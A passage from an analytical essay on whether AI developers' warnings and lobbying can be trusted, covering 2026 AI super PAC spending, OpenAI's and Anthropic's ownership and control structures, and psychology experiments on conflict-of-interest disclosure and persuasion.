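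The paper's main objection to the argument would stand even if every author had disclosed everything. Companies hold much of the evidence about AI's dangers and can choose what to publish, so a government that waits for proof may be waiting for firms that have no reason to supply it. Casper and colleagues propose starting with rules that produce evidence. They are less convincing when they set recent calls for caution about AI beside old statements about tobacco and climate change and invite the reader to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but an honest scientist who lacks evidence would use much the same words as a lobbyist who wants delay.

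*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little sign that companies use public comments to overwhelm officials with technical material, though they may not need to if they can explain their views in private meetings. Commenters in every group often cited their own work, so a long list of references does not show that a commenter is disinterested.

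### The 2026 campaign committees

Both sides spent far more on the 2026 elections than Open Philanthropy had on fellows. They worked through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, opposes strict AI regulation, especially by individual states. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its main rival is Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action.

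Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the money for The Intercept using federal election records. The figures appear in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026):

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Both networks, primary elections | $50.7 million |
| Part of that for or against Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
| Leading the Future, general election, to October 26 | $7.4 million |
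| Leading the Future, cash still in hand | $34 million |

Anthropic's $20 million equaled about two-fifths of what both networks spent in the primaries. Leading the Future's general election spending and remaining cash came to about twice Anthropic's gift. By early 2026, Anthropic's employees had donated $401,250 to campaigns supporting Bores and three other candidates, according to election records that Transformer compiled.

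Bores, a New York assembly member who wrote an AI safety bill, was running for Congress. The two networks spent 42 percent of their combined primary money on his race, which suggests that both saw it as a warning to other legislators. He lost in June and said afterwards that the money had helped draw attention to AI.

Voters needed to know who each network's donors were, though neither network had to convince them that those donors were disinterested. The more serious disclosure question concerns Leading the Future, which sent over $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Public First Action is not fully transparent either, because nonprofits of its type don't have to publish their donors' names. Anthropic announced its gift, but others may have given without announcing it.

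Campaign money affects legitimacy differently from advice because it helps decide who becomes a legislator. Voters still have the final say, so this falls far short of guardianship. But a member of Congress who owes a narrow victory to Public First will find it harder to judge Anthropic's next bill impartially. Fear of an attack by Leading the Future will make other members less willing to support any bill.

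Spending by AI committees did not reliably win elections. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans the committees supported in November lost, as did the South Carolina candidate who was their biggest general election bet. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." It had an obvious interest in saying so, and Republicans also lost many seats that year where AI money played no part. Bores, whom Public First supported, had also lost.

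## Ownership structures meant to limit private gain

Executives at an AI developer can hardly avoid having a financial stake in it, whereas an advocacy group can turn down its money. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit this problem by changing who profits from the company and who chooses its directors. If the limits hold, a legislator has less reason to suspect that a company's warnings are meant to make money. But the limits do not really constrain a company that can remove them at will, so they have to be hard to undo.

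### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit's board, that could take investment. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

Someone who invested $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion. If the stake would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap didn't affect returns below a hundredfold, so up to that point these investors had the same reasons to want fast growth as investors in any other start-up.

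The 2019 rules also allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold stakes in the company. Those who did had to recuse themselves from votes in which investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission.

### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board used its most important power on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Nearly all the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

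An independent review attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so the episode does not show what would have happened if the board had tried to stop a dangerous model. Nobody disputed that the directors could fire Altman, but their legal control was limited in practice because the employees could leave and take most of the company's value with them.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he owned no shares in OpenAI. A direct stake in the company therefore can't explain why he fought to return after the board fired him that November. An executive may care a great deal about running a company even if he owns none of it.

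### What replaced the cap

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. Investors and employees received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

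Whether this was a good deal for the charity depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, to simplify, that the old caps would have limited all investors and employees together to $200 billion, and ignore the right to extra shares:

| Value of the company | Charity's share under the cap | Charity's share at 26 percent |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
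| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $780 billion |

The new arrangement is better for the foundation if OpenAI does moderately well and far worse if OpenAI comes to dominate the economy, which is the case the cap was meant for. The foundation also now gains from each dollar of growth, as any shareholder does, while under the cap it gained only after investors had received their maximum returns.

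The foundation has more formal control than its 26 percent stake alone would give it. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Unless the committee intervenes, Altman or someone designated in his place decides whether to release a model.

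Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks these protections are better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where, Aprill says, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, is a nonvoting observer on the company's board.

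### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has never had a profit cap or a controlling charity. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, states that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

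This mostly lets the directors delay a profitable model for safety's sake with little fear that investors will sue them for it, without specifying how much weight they must give each interest. Delaware law, which governs the company, lets sufficiently large shareholders sue over how the directors balanced those interests, but gives no such right to people affected by its conduct.

Anthropic considered this legal latitude valuable but insufficient, so it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose directors who would use it well. The trust has five seats for trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In October four were serving: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Trustees serve renewable one-year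 terms and elect their own successors. A special share, Class T, lets them elect four of Anthropic's seven directors.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), taken from the Wall Street Journal, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions, but to stop a release, the trustees would have to work through the directors they elect. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the board decide such questions.

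The trust does not fully control even its four seats. One of the four is a "designated" director, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. If the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its occupant without cause, the board's nominating committee can object and put the matter to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

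The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. Jay Kreps, one of its directors, resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October. For at least five months, then, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, not the majority it was meant to have (four of seven). According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the charter then in force normally let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would usually have had the deciding vote if the board had split evenly.

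### The founders' vote and their pledges

Before the public offering, common shareholders elected two of the other three directors, and preferred shareholders, mostly investors, elected one. A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds one Class F share with 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the election of all three of those directors. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9 percent with other holders of the same class, however many shares Anthropic issues. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's.

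Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each holds about 240 million ordinary shares. At the offering price of $83, those shares are worth almost $20 billion, so a founder who kept the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

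The pledge is a costly signal, since someone who only wanted to be rich would be unlikely to make it. It goes less far than Dan Hendrycks's decision to give up his whole stake in Gray Swan, and it remains a promise until the founders hand over their shares.

The 50.1 percent vote does not show a commitment to safety, because founders with no interest in safety also want voting control. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares of technology companies with this structure have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, so investors have had little reason to punish founders for keeping control.

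### Wealth, growth and control

Critics who accuse Anthropic's leaders of self-interest and defenders who cite the pledges are often talking about different interests. At least three interests are involved, and the pledges reduce only one.

A 1 percent rise in the share price makes a founder with 240 million shares about $200 million richer. If the founder gave away 80 percent of those shares, the same rise would bring them about $40 million, which would still create a serious conflict of interest for almost anyone else. The founder may also want the donated shares to rise in value to benefit the causes those shares fund.

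Anthropic would have to keep growing even if its founders gave away all their shares. In *Anthropic After the IPO*, Zinner (2026) found that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 30, and roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Four quarters at its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion would bring in $67.2 billion, slightly less than the first year's commitments. The offering raised enough to cover those commitments, but the company has to grow to pay the rest.

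Suppliers also have some leverage over Anthropic that does not come from voting rights. After the offering, Amazon and Google held 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company in shares that carry no general vote. But suppliers' contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

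A founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep the same say over the Class F vote. Control matters even to people who don't care about money, perhaps more than to people who do, because someone convinced that AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to want to be in charge. Anthropic's filing, quoted by KSL, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." They may be, but Plato's guardians also had to give up private wealth, and that did not answer Dahl's objection that nobody could remove them.

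These differences determine which of Anthropic's proposals the pledges make more credible to a legislator. The pledges do most to weaken the suspicion that Anthropic's leaders exaggerate AI's dangers to get rich. They add much less credibility to the speed limit, which could protect a leading company's position regardless of who owned its shares. They add none to the October draft bill, whose disputed clauses limited the government's power to overrule Anthropic. A founder who wanted only control would have had as much reason to write those clauses as one who wanted money.

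### Who can undo the arrangements

| Arrangement | How it can change or end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Ended with the 2025 restructuring, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed |
| The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors | OpenAI and the attorneys general could agree to modify the terms of 2025 |
| Anthropic's status as a benefit corporation | Delaware law lets the directors and a majority of shareholder votes drop it, unless the charter demands more |
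| The trust's right to elect most directors | No expiry date, but open to amendment |
| The founders' 50.1 percent vote | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days |
| The founders' pledges | Depend on each founder, unless legally binding |

Anthropic's founders could not abandon the company's public purpose on their own, because the directors would have to propose the change and the trust elects most of the directors. This check works as long as the trust fills its seats. Once the founders' share expires, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which will slow any attempt by outside shareholders to take over the board.

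The rules for changing Anthropic's trust are the hardest to establish. Anthropic's outside lawyers, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. A critical blogger at AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the blogger reported finding no worse terms in the charter of the time but kept the same concerns.

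By September 2026 the charter had changed. It contained no clause that let other shareholders override the trust, and the trust's special share could not be converted into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. But in early October loops noted that the agreement governing the trust was still unpublished, and presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the agreement, which it has no obvious safety reason to keep secret.

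### Do the structures make costly choices possible?

Defenders argue that an ordinary company could not put safety ahead of profit for long, because its investors would replace the management. Anthropic's investors cannot do that. The company can point to costly decisions, such as using the first version of Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company.

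The sacrifice was large, but it was made before the trust existed, when Anthropic was a private company whose founders and investors mostly agreed about the risks. The six-week training delay Anthropic announced in November 2026 is a better test of the present structure. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and the delay counts somewhat against that reading. But the shares rose on the news, so the founders did not need special votes to protect them from angry investors. The structure will matter most when a delay is long enough to make the share price fall, which has not happened yet.

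Critics reply that companies make such commitments when they give up little by doing so, and revise them when the commitments begin to constrain them. Their best example is OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. In 2019 a hundredfold return was a remote possibility. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had arranged for the cap to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would turn a hundredfold limit into a thousandfold one in about 13 years. By October 2025 investors valued the company at about $500 billion, and a funding round led by the Japanese firm SoftBank would have shrunk if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI then restructured and removed the cap.

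OpenAI's structure may be revised again. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure kept OpenAI from getting a good price in its public offering, "it wouldn't surprise me" to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

Anthropic also revised its structure under pressure, but in a different direction. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the founders would have extra votes for the first time. This helped the company resist investors who might want it to move faster. It also gave the founders a board seat that investors had filled, which removed an outside check on them just as the company became more powerful.

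The critics' argument doesn't explain everything that happened at OpenAI. In December 2024 the company proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They could intervene because OpenAI's nonprofit is a charity, and state officials can go to court to protect a charity's assets. They allowed the company to remove its profit cap but insisted that the nonprofit keep control. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general has the same authority over it. If its founders, directors and trustees all agreed to loosen their own restrictions, the people those restrictions are meant to protect could not vote on the change or sue to stop it.

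## Experiments on trust, disclosure and self-interest

Disclosure forms, unpaid advisory posts and pledges to give away shares make a company's warnings more credible only if listeners respond sensibly to these measures. Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond, mostly using students, small sums of money and questions unrelated to AI.

### What trust depends on

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something important to you, whether or not you can monitor or control it. They trace trust to a person's general readiness to trust others and to three perceptions of the other party:

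- Ability, meaning skill in a particular area. An employee may deserve trust with a technical analysis but not with an important customer.
- Benevolence, meaning a wish to do good to the person trusting, apart from any profit motive.
- Integrity, meaning adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable. Always putting profit first is consistent, but it doesn't count unless that person accepts the principle.

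A serious lack of any one of the three can undermine trust. A financial stake mainly casts doubt on a frontier developer's benevolence, not its ability. Arguments about Anthropic's credibility often go wrong when a defender cites the quality of its research and a critic cites its share price. Both can be right, because these points concern different grounds for trust.

The model fits politics imperfectly. Mayer and colleagues designed it for two specific parties in an organisation, such as a mentor and a junior colleague. They treat benevolence as a personal attachment, which a company can hardly have to the public, so its integrity probably matters more.

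The experiments also separate trust from cooperation. People can work with someone they distrust if an outside power would punish a betrayal. In Gujarat, back-checks and fixed pay made pollution auditors report more truthfully, without anyone having to find more honest auditors.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the common aim of increasing trust. In *How to trust intelligently* (2013), she argues that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. Trust is well placed when the other party is reliable, competent and honest in the matter at hand. She remarks in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* that people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. She warns in her Reith Lecture *Trust and Transparency* that transparency destroys secrecy but may not limit deception.

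By O'Neill's standard, a disclosure works if it brings listeners' beliefs closer to the truth, whether it raises or lowers their trust.

### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams compared messages from a criminal and a prosecutor about how much power the law should have. The criminal had little effect when he argued for his own interests, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement (Rozenberg Quarterly, *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*). Readers could not explain that position by self-interest, so they gave more weight to the possibility that he was right.

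Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken examined the reasoning behind this effect in 1978. *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes their experiment. Participants read about a town whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. In every version, a lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of the environment. Some participants read that he had earlier ties to industry, others that he had ties to environmentalists. The researchers also varied his audience, which was either company workers or a group of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

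When the speech matched the speaker's background, participants thought he was sincere but that his past had distorted his view of the facts (a "knowledge bias"). When it matched what his audience wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere (a "reporting bias"). In both cases he was less persuasive than when his speech defied expectations.

AI companies face both suspicions. David Sacks alleged a reporting bias when he called Anthropic's warnings a strategy. Critics who say that people worried about AI mostly talk to and fund one another allege a knowledge bias. A founder who gives away 80 percent of their shares weakens the first suspicion but barely weakens the second, since a generous person can still have a distorted view of the facts.

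A company that asks for regulation is harder to interpret than Walster's criminal, because listeners disagree about whether regulation would hurt it. Suppose a legislator initially thinks a danger is as likely to be real as not, and then hears a developer warn of it while asking for a law. With invented numbers, the warning should change the legislator's belief as follows:

| Effect of the law on the developer | Chance it would warn if the danger is real | Chance it would warn if the danger is not real | Probability of danger after the warning |
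|---|---|---|---|
| Costs it a great deal | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Helps it somewhat | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Helps it so much that it would always give the same warning | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. The same words are strong evidence of danger in the first row and no evidence in the third, but they don't make the danger less likely in any row. Anthropic's supporters tend to assume something like the first row and Sacks something like the third. Usually only the developer knows its costs well enough to tell which row applies.

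People don't always reward a speaker for surprising them. Wood cites a 1968 experiment in which a speaker who said what everyone expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker nobody knew anything about. She also suspected that people who strongly disagree with a message would refuse to attribute it to the facts, whoever delivered it. If so, a developer that warns of human extinction may get less credit for candour than one that warns of an increase in cyberattacks, even if the first warning would harm its interests more.

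### The jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that people told about an adviser's conflict of interest can fall far short of perfectly rational, well-informed listeners, who would discount the advice by the right amount. Cain's doctoral thesis gives the details.

The researchers assigned 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to be advisers or estimators. The experiment used six jars of coins over six rounds, with values from $10.01 to $27.06. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. They gave a written suggestion of its value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were off by more than $5. The researchers then picked one round at random and paid each student's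 earnings from it.

In one of three groups, advisers were paid on the same scale as estimators, so both wanted an accurate guess. In the other two, advisers earned money only if the estimator guessed too high. They received $1 if the guess was at least 50 cents too high, rising to $5.50 if it was more than $5 too high. Estimators in one of these two groups were not told about this incentive. In the other, a line in large bold type beneath the adviser's suggestion disclosed that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator's guess was.

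All the advisers also recorded their private estimates of each jar's value and earned a bonus for accuracy. The jars' true average value was $18.16.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
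| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed conflict of interest exaggerated by about $3 over their private estimates. When the conflict was disclosed to estimators, advisers exaggerated by about $7. Estimators who had read the disclosure moved roughly $2.50 further from the advice than those who had not, which was too little to offset the $4 increase in the advice.

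Individual guesses were worse under disclosure, even though their average, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Estimators varied in how much they discounted the advice, and guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low. The average is a poor measure of whether disclosure helped the estimators, because each was paid for their own accuracy, not the group's.

Cain suggests two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which Cain calls moral licensing. A later experiment supports the second explanation. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that participants judged deliberately misleading advice to be less unethical if a disclosure came before it.

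The evidence that disclosure led to bigger exaggerations and errors is fairly strong. The evidence on earnings is weaker, because the p-values for the effect of disclosure were 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold. The task was also awkward because students tended to undervalue the jars. An inflated suggestion therefore sometimes happened to be closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it ended up further away.

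Cain therefore recalculated the earnings as if each jar had been worth what unconflicted advisers thought it was. By this measure, estimators would have earned $2.42 a round with no conflict of interest and $1.89 with an undisclosed one, and disclosing the conflict would have cut their earnings to $1.42.

### Houses, second opinions and a replication

The researchers' next experiment dealt with some of these weaknesses. They asked 261 people to estimate what four houses in Pittsburgh had sold for. Estimators had a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house, while advisers also saw tax valuations and the prices of comparable homes. Each estimator worked with the same adviser for all four rounds, and the advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. This time estimators discounted conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. They still earned less with disclosure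 than without it, because the advisers' extra exaggeration outweighed the benefit.

A number can influence people's estimates even when they are clearly warned about it. Cain and Moore gave 112 students false figures for quantities such as the population of the United States, half of them 50 percent too high and half 50 percent too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone trying to raise or lower their answers. Others read that it was random, or got a vague notice, like those brokerage firms print, that the source may have been trying to influence them. Students' answers followed the figures they had seen, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

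Loewenstein and colleagues report that, in another of their experiments, participants gave conflicted advice less weight only if they received unconflicted advice at the same time, knew which was which, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A legislative hearing can include two witnesses, but it is less likely that one of them is known to be free of conflicts, and AI companies' advice is rarely as plainly wrong as a $40 valuation of a $15 jar.

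Later research has made the overall result less certain. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2019 direct replication by Sunita Sah as successful, but Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made the people receiving advice less accurate. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) cites three studies in which disclosure improved the quality of advice. One penalized biased advisers, and another gave participants many rounds of feedback.

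In a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?*, the original experimenters call their experiment stylised and say they do not think its result, that disclosure backfired, is general. They also observe that disclosure can protect advisers from legal liability and put off bigger reforms, so conflicted people have reasons to favour it even if it does not help their listeners.

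### Pressure on the person receiving advice

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, in *The Burden of Disclosure*, recruited 240 members of the public at a truck parked in Pittsburgh. Half of them advised the other half on which of two dice to roll for a prize. Die A was better, with prizes that included a $20 Amazon voucher, and 98 percent of people in an earlier test preferred it. Some advisers would get their own roll whichever die the other person chose. The rest would get one only if the other person chose die B, and some of these had to disclose this in a written note.

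The adviser handed over the recommendation and watched the other person choose. Among people whose adviser had a conflict of interest and recommended die B, 81 percent followed the advice when they knew about the conflict, compared with 53 percent when they didn't.

They followed the advice even though they trusted it less and were less pleased with their choice, because they felt uncomfortable about refusing and wanted to help. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, since "I gain if you choose B" can sound like a request. Refusing can also seem like an accusation of dishonesty. Participants who listened to a recording of a doctor with a financial interest in a treatment said they would be uneasy about turning the treatment down, because this might imply that the doctor was corrupt.

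In five of the six die-roll experiments, both people had the same information about the prizes. Participants could therefore check the advice, but they often followed it anyway.

The pressure was weaker when:

- someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict;
- the adviser did not know that the other person knew;
- people could change their minds later; or
- people made their choice in private.

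A legislature could easily arrange some of this. Committee staff could give members a note on each witness's financial interests before a hearing, and members could wait several days before deciding. A company executive who explains over dinner how much a bill matters to the firm creates the opposite conditions. But the final vote has to be public because voters need to know how their representatives voted.

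Legislators often turn down lobbyists, so embarrassment probably affects them less than it affected strangers at a truck. But they have stronger reasons to comply than politeness, especially when a company asking for their help also funds election campaigns.

### When suspicion goes too far

Many people ignore conflicts of interest even when they know about them. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 90 percent of patients had little or no worry about researchers' financial ties to drug companies. Doctors reading about drug trials, however, can give such ties too much weight.

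In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial and whether its summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health or did not mention funding. Of the 503 doctors contacted, 269 replied.

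The doctors accurately told good trials from bad ones. But they were much less willing to prescribe a drug if a company had paid for the trial than if the government had (odds ratio 0.52). A doctor with an even chance of being willing to prescribe after a government-funded trial would have had about a one-in-three chance after a company-funded one. This drop in willingness was about as large for rigorous trials as for weak ones.

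It was reasonable for the doctors to discount company-funded trials somewhat, because companies may publish their favourable trials and withhold others, and a doctor can't detect that from a summary of one trial. The doctors also took trial quality into account. Their odds of prescribing were about three times as high after a high-quality trial as after a medium-quality one, which more than offset the effect of company funding. But many large drug trials have industry funding, so a doctor who discounts them all may withhold a treatment that works.

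The same could happen with AI. Developers run many of the tests of frontier models because they have the models, the computers and the staff. If a legislator gave a careful, repeatable test of a dangerous capability no more credit than a press release, they might miss a real danger. Developers would also have less reason to pay for careful tests if they got no credit for the care. The same applies when an AI investor funds economic research on the costs of regulation.

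### Whom the public trusts to manage AI

Surveys show that Americans do not much trust either AI companies or the government. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024. It asked how confident they were that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and that the US government would regulate it effectively.

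| Little or no confidence in | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 59% | 55% |
| The US government | 62% | 53% |

About 60 percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in the companies, compared with 39 percent of those at private firms. People at companies may be biased in favour of their employers, may have joined because they already trusted them, or may know about precautions that outsiders can't see. Similarly, Pham-Kanter's study of drug advisers left it unclear whether payments changed experts' opinions or followed from them.

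The wording of a question also affects the answers. When Pew asked people in 25 countries in early 2025 whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 44 percent of Americans said they did and 47 percent said they did not. That 47 percent is well below the 62 percent in the earlier survey, perhaps because some people think better of their country than of its government.

In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, surveyed about 3,100 American adults. Seventy-two percent wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than wanted the government or the companies to do it. That preference helps explain why developers are eager to announce outside evaluators. The survey does not show whether people would consider a particular evaluator independent if they knew who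 had chosen it or where its staff used to work.

These surveys measure perceived legitimacy, and O'Neill's distinction applies to them too. If companies behaved badly, low confidence in them would be well placed, and an advertising campaign that raised confidence would do harm. The surveys also predate the attack on Hugging Face and Amodei's call to slow down, either of which may have changed people's minds.

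Trusting a company to behave responsibly is also different from believing its warnings. Someone who thinks AI developers are reckless may find their warnings more convincing for that reason, or may dismiss them as marketing. Researchers could separate these reactions by showing people the same warning attributed to a frontier developer, a rival, an academic and a government laboratory. They could also tell some participants that the proposed law would cost the speaker money and others that it would help the speaker. If the results followed the pattern of the 1978 experiment, the developer's warning would be most persuasive when the law would hurt the developer.

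### From the laboratory to political advocacy

Estimators in the coin experiment knew which way to adjust because they knew that their advisers wanted a high guess, but legislators often don't know this about the people advising them. Critics accuse Anthropic both of exaggerating the danger and of asking for too little regulation, and a disclosure that someone owns shares in the company is consistent with both accusations. A more useful disclosure would describe how the particular bill would affect the company and its main competitors, although the population experiment suggests that knowing the direction of a bias is not enough to correct for it.

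Legislators also get little feedback, and someone who votes on an AI safety law may never find out whether the danger was real. The coin estimators did no better even when researchers told them the true values after each of the last three rounds, though three rounds is a short time to learn.

In other ways, legislators are better off than the students. They have staff, can take months, and hear from a company's opponents, who have an incentive to expose exaggeration. Advisers in the experiments were anonymous and lost nothing by misleading people, whereas a company that misleads Congress may face the same committee again next year. These differences should reduce the exaggeration that Cain and colleagues found, at least for claims that others can check.

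Public disclosure can also change the behaviour of the people who must disclose, however their audience reacts. Field evidence from medicine is mixed. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a disclosure law in Massachusetts reduced doctors' prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. Prescriptions fell for cheap generic drugs as well as branded ones, so it is unclear whether patients benefited. A federal law of 2012 hardly changed the average payment from drug companies to doctors, but companies began paying larger amounts to fewer doctors. In states that published the payments, doctors who had accepted less than $100 received less afterwards, while those who had accepted more than $100 received more. Publicity seems to have discouraged small ties but done little about the large ones, which were the main reason for the laws.
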